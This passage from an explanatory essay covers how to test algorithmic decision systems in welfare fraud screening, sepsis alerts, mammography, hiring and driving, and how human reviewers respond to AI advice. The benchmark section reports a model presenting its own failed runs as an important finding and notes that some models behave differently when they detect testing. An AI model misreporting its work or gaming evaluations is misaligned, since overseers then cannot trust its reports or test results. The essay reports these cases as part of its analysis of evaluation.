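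Matching information to its readers also helps with DWP's worry about fraudsters. Rudin doubts that secrecy is generally necessary, because a score that people can game is probably badly designed, and raising a credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. This argument works better for lending than for fraud detection, since a fraudster who learns that new bank accounts attract checks can use an old one and still commit fraud. But DWP could show auditors every feature in confidence, and tell claimants which document is missing or which entry looks wrong, without publishing the model.

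Each kind of transparency supports different judgements by different people.

| Kind | What it can support | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure about how a system was made | Judging whether its purpose, data and labels suit the task; tracing where a bias arose | Buyers, regulators, researchers |
| Explanation of a decision | Challenging that decision, if the explanation is faithful | The person affected, the official in charge |
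| Access for outside examiners | Measuring error rates independently, overall and by group | Auditors, researchers |
| Functional transparency | Spotting an unacceptable rule or a missing factor | Specialists, or anyone if the rules are few |
| Structural transparency | Finding faults in the code | Engineers |
| Run transparency | Finding wrong entries or biased records | Auditors, and claimants who can see their own files |

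## What testing would justify reliance in high-stakes use

An auditor with full access to the claims-screening system could still give it an easy test. She could run it on old claims from the same office, claims from another city, or live claims that people are waiting for, and a good result would mean something different in each case. The table lists the usual kinds of test. Each one, down to the randomised trial, gives better evidence than the one above it that using the system will do good. Monitoring then checks whether it still does.

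| Test | What testers do | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Score old cases that developers kept out of training | The model has learned more than its training examples | Faults that all the old records share |
| Data from another site | Score cases from a different hospital, office or city | The model works outside the place that produced it | Recent changes, and how staff use the output |
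| Silent running | Score current cases but hide the results from staff | Accuracy today, compared with existing practice | How staff use the output |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which cases get the system | Whether using the system changes outcomes | Rare harms, other places, later versions |
| Monitoring after release | Keep checking results in use | New faults and rising error rates | What would have happened without the system |

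### Old cases and new places

A developer can test a model in an afternoon on records held back from training, and drop a bad one before it affects anybody. But those records come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same wrong labels and leave out the same people. Amsterdam's welfare department had this problem with Smart Check, a model for picking out benefit applications that deserved investigation. The department trained it on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". Under the old procedure, staff had flagged only about 7% of people, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

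A test can overstate a model's precision, the share of flagged applications that deserve investigation, if such applications are more common in the test than in real use. A model that catches 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 20% of the rest would have a precision of 80% in a test where half the applications deserved investigation, but only 23% in real use if 7% did.

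This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to build a system and the cases it is later used on. The mix of people can also change, for example when a factory closes and many of its workers apply for benefits at once. Or the same facts can come to indicate something different, as when irregular pay becomes common. A tester who knows the new base rate can correct the precision figure, as above. But if the mix of people or the meaning of the facts has changed, sensitivity and the false positive rate may change too, and testers can measure by how much only with new cases.

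The best-known failure on new cases involves a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A team led by Andrew Wong published an outside test in 2021. Others followed, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which covered two county emergency departments. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, across several such tests, the model ranked patients poorly and its stated risks were inaccurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, given one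 patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score between 47% and 83% of the time, depending on the study, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons why Epic's own tests had shown better results. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. Epic had also tested the model against labels that were not based on clinical criteria. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of such models, adds that hospitals differ in their patients, practices and data quality.

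In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust using its own past patients' records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Chance of ranking a sepsis case above another | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
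| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Epic's own tests had put the new version's ranking accuracy at 83% to 86%. The company's figures were fair this time, but they would still have been a poor guide for any one hospital. Doctors in Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so they would have caught fewer if they had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

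The 60% figure does not cover all sepsis cases. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless staff have a blood count result, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. Doctors may well have spotted many of the others without help, but a hospital manager who saw only the 60% figure would expect too much.

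Outside testing also does little good if buyers ignore it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Silent running and a live pilot

The sepsis study counted a patient as a sepsis case only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient would then count as a case that the model had correctly predicted. Running a model silently prevents this, because staff never see the scores. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. They did run the old version in the background for comparison, and the sepsis rate did not change significantly after the switch, which suggests that the new alerts were not creating many cases.

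Amsterdam tested Smart Check in a way close to silent running before letting it affect anyone. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Staff using the old procedure had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

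The city then corrected the model by reweighting its training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. A mistake on a heavily weighted example counts for more in training, so the model became more likely to select Western applicants for investigation and less likely to select non-Western ones. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model chose applications for investigation better than a member of staff could, and treated people more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

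In mid-2023, the city tried the corrected model on live applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other people, the reverse of the original bias, and wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations and more rejections per investigation, but the number of investigations rose, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than before. The city dropped the project in November 2023.

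Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, probably because positive cases were so common in the training data. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the new bias, which nobody has firmly explained. The correction may have fitted the earlier applications too closely. Cases that developers have used to find and fix a fault are no longer an independent test of the fix. Chance could also have contributed. If equal numbers of men and women applied, the city would have needed roughly 200 wrong flags in each group to rule out chance as the explanation for a 22% gap.

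Another flaw in the pilot was that the model completely replaced the first check by staff, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city could have kept the comparison by sending a random share of applications through the old procedure.

### A randomised trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers tested software for breast cancer screening by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as was standard practice. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

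| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. They were a good main outcome for the trial because some cancers grow too slowly to ever harm the patient. Software that found more of these would raise sensitivity without helping anyone, and it would not reduce the number of interval cancers.

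The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed. This shows that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure, but the trial was too small to show that it was better, as Gommers and colleagues acknowledge in a quotation in Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Although the trial included a very large number of women, there were only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. To distinguish a 12% reduction from chance, the trial would have needed more than 500,000 women.

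The gain in sensitivity is better supported, and it was found for invasive cancers but not for the early, contained kind that is most likely to be harmless. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the trial also showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers found. Together, these results give Swedish clinics good reason to use the software as the trial did.

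The trial's results are weaker grounds for anyone else to rely on the software, because the trial tested a combination of software, radiologists and rules for dividing the work. A country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram would compare the software with a different standard, and might save much less work.

A benefits office could run a similar trial by randomly assigning claims to the screen or to the usual checks. It would then compare the two groups on money lost, waiting times and the number of honest claimants who gave up. To measure the losses, it would have to audit a random sample of claims from both groups, including claims that nobody had flagged.

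### Monitoring after release

Some faults appear only when a system is in use. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". Amsterdam's pilot supports her view. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city had gone to great lengths beforehand and was confident that its system was fair. If Weerts is right, the first people a system assesses are always part of the test, so there is reason to start with few people and correct mistakes quickly.

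Monitoring requires a count of cases as well as failures. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents rarely record how much people used the system, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Ten complaints about the claims screen would be alarming after 100 flags, but might be reassuring after 100,000 if claimants knew how to complain.

The office also has to distinguish a real change from noise. The screen flags 800 claims in each batch with a precision of 25%. Chance alone would move the measured precision between about 22% and 28% between batches, so a fall to 20% deserves attention. If the office checked only 80 flags, the range would be about 15% to 35%, and it could not tell a real fall to 20% from chance.

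A system that works can also make its own record look worse. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early, and the treatment prevents sepsis. The hospital's data would record the alert as a false alarm, and a model retrained on that data would learn to rate similar patients as low risk. Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution to this problem. Handling a small random share of cases without the system would help, but doctors could reasonably refuse to withhold an alert they believe saves lives.

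### How many cases are enough

Before counting failures, testers have to decide what a failure is. Pan and colleagues count a system as working properly if it notices that its information is incomplete and passes the case to a person. They count a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure, because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time.

Suppose a system then handles *n* cases without failing. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

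(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A record of 300 cases without a failure is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure raises the number needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

For very rare failures, testing alone cannot provide enough evidence. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore also study how each part can fail and what happens if it does, and nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures in a reactor. Developers understand the inside of a neural network much less well,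 so they have less evidence to add to their test results.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the test cases are independent. If testers make 3,000 claims by changing the names on 100 originals, they have closer to 100 independent cases. Wrongly assuming independence can also make a second check look better than it is. Two AI reviewers that each miss one improper claim in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. If both reviewers always missed the same claims, the second would add nothing.

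A large test can still contain very few people from a small group. If 5% of the 3,000 claimants belong to a minority, the test includes 150 of them, and finding no failures among those 150 shows only that the failure rate for that group is probably below 2%.

When failures do occur, the uncertainty has two sides. In the invented office, the screen caught 40 of the 50 improper claims in group B, a sensitivity of 80%. One standard method, Wilson's, gives a 95% interval of

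[*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *q* is the observed share, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. With *q* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. So the screen might miss one improper claim in three in group B, or only one in nine. In group A, where it caught 160 of 200, the interval is 74% to 85%. The office reported equal sensitivity for the two groups, but these figures would also fit a gap of ten percentage points in either direction.

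Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. To estimate group B's sensitivity to within three percentage points, the office would need nearly 700 improper claims. Only 1% of group B's claims are improper, so the office would have to check almost 70,000 of the group's claims at random to find that many.

### Why benchmark scores transfer poorly

Companies usually advertise general-purpose models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can have thousands of tasks, so the scores are often statistically precise. But the tasks are not the work a buyer wants done, and the distribution shift between the two can be severe.

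*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks that its employees do and judged the results by the standard it expects of its staff. None met that standard, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer who chose the top model on the index would still have needed someone to correct its work.

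In an earlier round with slightly older models, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave three reasons why models' benchmark scores do not always match the usefulness of their work. Benchmark designers often want to measure progress over earlier models, so they do not compare the results with what people can do. They also favour tasks that a computer can grade easily. Companies sometimes train models specifically to score well on the benchmark.

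Their examples show how much judgement a score can leave out. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment and set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report was complete might have passed this work. The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean 65% of the work is done, since the models may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have sent back every one of these pieces of work.

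Models may also have seen the answers to test questions. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5.2 on coding tasks and removed 63 of its solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training data (Endor Labs, *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*). The model's code passed functional tests on 64.8% of tasks but security tests on only 36.9%, so a buyer who looked only at the first figure would have learned little about its security. Some benchmarks are themselves flawed. In October 2026, Epoch reported that it had judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

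Epoch's test has limits too. The October round had only 11 tasks, and a model that passed all 11 could still have a true failure rate of up to 24%. The tasks also came from a research group's work, so they are no better than a benchmark as a direct guide to benefit claims. Other organisations can still copy the method. A benefits office could take several hundred of its own closed files, which no vendor has seen, and have experienced staff write down what a good recommendation would contain. It could then grade the model's work against those answers before running it silently on current claims.

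Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a language model than about a simple scoring formula.

All this evidence applies only to the version tested, so Pan and colleagues advise organisations to retest whatever an update could affect. Retesting matters even when average accuracy improves. If an update raises accuracy from 95% to 97%, the new version's errors could all be on cases that the old version got right, and staff who had learned where the old version went wrong would be checking the wrong cases. Updates can also improve one property and leave another unchanged. In Endor Labs' tests, Fable 5.2 was 72% cheaper than Fable 5.1 and took a median of 1.9 minutes per task instead of 7.2, but its code was no more secure. Rerunning the old test cases is an easy first check, provided the vendor has not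 trained the new version on them.

### When testing seems too slow or too expensive

Many developers and managers would say that these standards are unrealistic. Their argument runs:

1. Strong tests cost a lot and take years.
2. Developers replace models faster than that, so the results will describe software that nobody uses any more.
3. While everyone waits, people go without the benefits of a better system.
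4. So organisations should introduce promising systems now and correct the faults they find.

Each premise has some merit. The mammography trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main results in January 2026. Epoch tested Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and had to test its successor in November. If the trial's figures hold elsewhere, a clinic that waits will miss about seven more of every 100 cancers at screening than it would with the software. Existing practice may also be no better tested than the software. Amsterdam measured its own staff's bias against women to have something to compare the model with.

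But premise 3 assumes that the new system is better, which is what the tests are meant to determine. Hospitals that installed the first sepsis model presumably thought it would help, and Amsterdam believed that Smart Check was fairer than its staff. Premise 2 is a good reason to prefer tests that an organisation can repeat quickly, but it also means that an old result justifies less reliance than the organisation may think. Premise 1 is true mainly of large trials. A hospital can test a model at modest cost on its own stored records, or by running it for a few months without showing clinicians the output. An organisation that has to introduce a system in stages can choose at random which offices get it first, so that the planned rollout also provides a randomised comparison.

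The better reply is that the evidence should depend on what a mistake would do and whether anyone can undo it. US aviation rules already work this way, sorting failures into tiers with an explicit probability for each. The 3/*n* rule gives a rough version for other decisions. Let *H* be the harm from one failure and *T* the average harm per case that the organisation is prepared to risk. After *n* clean cases, the average harm is probably no more than 3*H*/*n*, so the number of clean cases it needs is about

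*n* = 3*H*/*T*.

Suppose the benefits office accepts a risk of £1 per claim. If a failure costs a claimant £150 in late fees and borrowing, the office needs about 450 clean cases. If a failure could make someone lose their home, and the office values that harm at £30,000, it needs 90,000. It probably cannot get that many, but it can reduce the harm. If it kept paying people while it checked their claims, a wrong flag might do them £10 of harm in time and worry, and 30 clean cases would be enough by this formula.

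The formula oversimplifies the decision. A risk of £1 per claim comes to £10 million over 10 million claims, so a system that handles more people needs a lower limit. Some people would refuse to put a price on losing a home, and could fairly ask for a randomised trial before any wide use that carries that risk. The office that would pay for the test has an interest in setting *H* low, so claimants or an independent body should have a say in the figure.

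Counting a mistake as reversible also assumes that somebody will notice it in time and have the power to reverse it. In most organisations, that depends on the staff who review the system's output.

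## Human judgement as the alternative and as a safeguard

Defenders of automated decisions argue that officials, recruiters and judges make so many mistakes that software would be an improvement. They also reassure people that someone checks what the software produces. These arguments are in tension, because an official too biased or careless to decide a case may also be too biased or careless to check the software's decision. Both could still be right if people and software tend to make different mistakes.

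### The human baseline

The claim about improvement depends on an argument about standards:

1. Somebody or something has to decide who gets a job, a loan or bail.
2. The people who decide now are biased and inconsistent.
3. A replacement only needs to do better than whatever it replaces.
4. So an organisation can justifiably rely on a system that makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than its staff, even if the system is biased too.

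Premise 2 is well supported. According to Mullainathan, different judges in American criminal courts treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge treats cases differently from day to day. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 experiment in which résumés with typically white names got 50% more calls from employers than résumés with typically Black names.

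Showing that software does better is harder. The best-known attempt concerns bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues used records of New York City arrests to train a model that predicts which defendants will miss their court dates. They estimated that following the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates.

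Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which makes it hard to compare a model's decisions with a judge's. Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing judges whose cases were assigned largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Their defendants are alike on average, so the model can choose ten more to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better than the strict judge.

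This method tests only the model's choices about whom else to jail. The two headline figures come from a simulation that also releases people whom judges had jailed, on the assumption that these people would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. But judges also see things the records leave out, such as whether a defendant's family came to court. If they use that information well, the people they jailed were riskier than released defendants with similar records, and the simulation overstates the model's performance.

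Driving allows a more direct comparison, because a crash is visible whether a person or a computer is driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Over roughly 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is more sceptical, because crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

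Even if the figures are right, they do not cover everything. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt and nothing crashed, so the crash rate would not include these incidents. Waymo had also offered freeway trips in California for only a year, so an average over all its miles may be a poor guide to its safety on freeways. At the American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles, which is too few for a comparison.

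Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older versions drove many of those miles. Remote staff also help the cars when they get stuck, so the comparison is between human drivers and a combination of software and people. Reimer also rejects premise 3. He considers human drivers a reasonable starting point, but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

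### What a better average leaves out

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually try another, but this helps less when many employers use the same software. Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people each apply to five employers. If human recruiters independently reject 20% of these applicants by mistake, they make about 1,000 wrong rejections. The chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so probably nobody is rejected by all of them. Now suppose all five employers use one program that wrongly rejects only 15% of applicants, and always the same people. The number of wrong rejections falls to 750, but 150 people are rejected by all five employers.

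The program is better by the standard in premise 3, yet it has created a group of good applicants whom no employer will hire. Human inconsistency is a fault according to premise 2, but it also gives applicants a second chance. How serious this shared rejection is in practice depends on how independent recruiters' mistakes are. Employers who share a prejudice will reject the same people even without software, and employers may set up the same program differently.

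Using one system everywhere also has an advantage, because a correction reaches everyone. When Obermeyer and colleagues found that a hospital tool was predicting the wrong thing, its manufacturer could test a better target on millions of patients at once. No one could change the habits of thousands of doctors that way. A tester can also run a program on the same application twice, changing only the name, whereas a recruiter would remember the first application. These are good reasons to prefer software whose owner lets outsiders test it and acts on the results.

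But human bias can also be measured. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull first developed a way to measure racial discrimination in judges' bail decisions, although outcomes are known only for released defendants, and then extended it to algorithms. So the advantage of software lies more in correcting bias than in detecting it. Corrections can still fail, as when Amsterdam tried to correct its welfare model and reversed the bias by nationality.

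Making fewer mistakes overall also does not settle what an organisation owes to the people it wrongly refuses. If officials wrongly refuse 100 honest claimants, a new system might wrongly refuse only 60, including 40 whom the officials would have paid. The office can truthfully tell those 40 people that the new system makes fewer mistakes, but this only explains why it bought the system and does not justify refusing them money they are entitled to.

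The office might reply that 80 other people now get money they would not have had, and that their claims count just as much. This is a strong reason to choose the system over the officials. It does not reduce what the office owes the 40 once it knows about the mistake, any more than a surgeon's low death rate excuses her from treating a complication. The baseline argument can therefore justify letting the system make the first decision instead of people, but not removing the means of correcting it.

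Premise 3 also assumes that the organisation is choosing between people and software. Most organisations instead show the software's output to the staff who make the decisions, so they need to know how well people decide when they can see it.

### Relying too much and too little

In a 2004 article on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See argued that people's trust in a machine should match what it can do. People then rely on it appropriately, using it where it works well and not where it doesn't. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* applies this idea to individual pieces of advice, which gives four possible results.

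| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Appropriate acceptance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Automation bias, which aviation researchers described first, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that should have stopped you. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to avoid software even when it predicts better than people do. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* describes experiments in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but having a little control over its output made them more willing to use it. The same person can show both tendencies, depending on the task and recent experience.

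Both matter for whether review helps. Suppose a system's yes-or-no outputs are right a share *a* of the time. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *d* of the right ones. The share that is right after review is

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

This is higher than *a* only if *c*/*d* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), a threshold that rises as the system becomes more accurate. When a system is right 90% of the time, reviewers improve the results only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The flags in the invented benefits office are right only 25% of the time, so reviewers there would improve the results even if they were twice as likely to overturn a right flag as a wrong one.

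### Experiments with reviewers

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by about a quarter of the typical spread of scores (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and to worsen them where the AI was better.

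In one of the experiments, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, which involved identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who could identify the birds could also tell when the AI was wrong.

The better of the person and the AI is a demanding standard, and combinations of the two usually did better than people alone. Radiologists using AI in the Swedish mammography trial also did better than radiologists working without it. The experiments date from before July 2023, and most of the AI they tested was much weaker than current models. By the formula above, stronger models make it harder for reviewers to add anything, unless the reviewers improve as well.

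Medical experiments show more clearly what happens when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also reports that experts are less likely to follow wrong advice, though the mammogram results show that experience does not fully protect them.

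Even doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

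Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so part of the drop is simply the loss of help. A simulation by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allows the other comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with computer-simulated patients, some with a diagnostic assistant and some without. With the assistant, they included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it. (One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.)

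When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions made the same mistake 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see them. The difference could be due to chance. Either way, a doctor working without the suggestions would have failed to catch the assistant's mistake in more than a third of these cases, because the case misled both in the same way.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Most of the possible gain was lost, perhaps because the doctors distrusted the model or did not know how to question it.

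### Reviewing biased recommendations

Many employers answer worries about biased hiring software by saying that their recruiters review applications too. In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington (2025).

Wilson and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They recruited 528 Americans online, most with little or no hiring experience, and asked them to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was an unqualified candidate included to hide the study's purpose. Participants had four minutes, and in most rounds they saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system.

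Without recommendations, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. For well-paid jobs, they favoured white candidates 90% of the time when the system recommended only white candidates, and favoured non-white candidates about as often when it recommended only non-white candidates. Milder bias had a milder effect, with participants' choices closely matching the system's. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when the system recommended only non-white candidates.

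The participants had no strong reason to resist the recommendations, because the candidates were equally good and any single one was defensible. The bias would show only over a long series of recommendations. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people would follow a recommendation to hire somebody unsuitable, but it is a good model of how a recruiter, who also sees one shortlist at a time, can miss bias. A recruiter may even pick up the system's bias, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments.

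Professionals follow advice less closely, but this does not protect applicants much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 people in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs applying for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well at a task or repaid more money. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

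The participants followed neither model closely. They picked the applicant it clearly favoured only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, although most would have earned more by always following it. The warning made no difference, since they followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as much as the fair one. Without a model's advice, they had slightly favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Reviewers can evidently pass on a model's bias even when they ignore most of its advice.

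### Whether explanations help

On average, explaining an AI's advice has not done much to help reviewers see what is wrong with it. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments in which the AI explained its output and those in which it didn't. Gaudeul and colleagues showed participants how much each fact about an applicant, including gender, had counted, and this did not stop the discrimination. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

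The form of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and three groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis in different forms.

| What radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis alone | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 75% |
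| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 65% for the first listed |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% |

Radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 followed the first one 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses only 30% of the time, but those who saw a diagnosis alone did about as well. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors catch errors, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice to follow. On cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this comparison left out many of the cases where advice could matter most.

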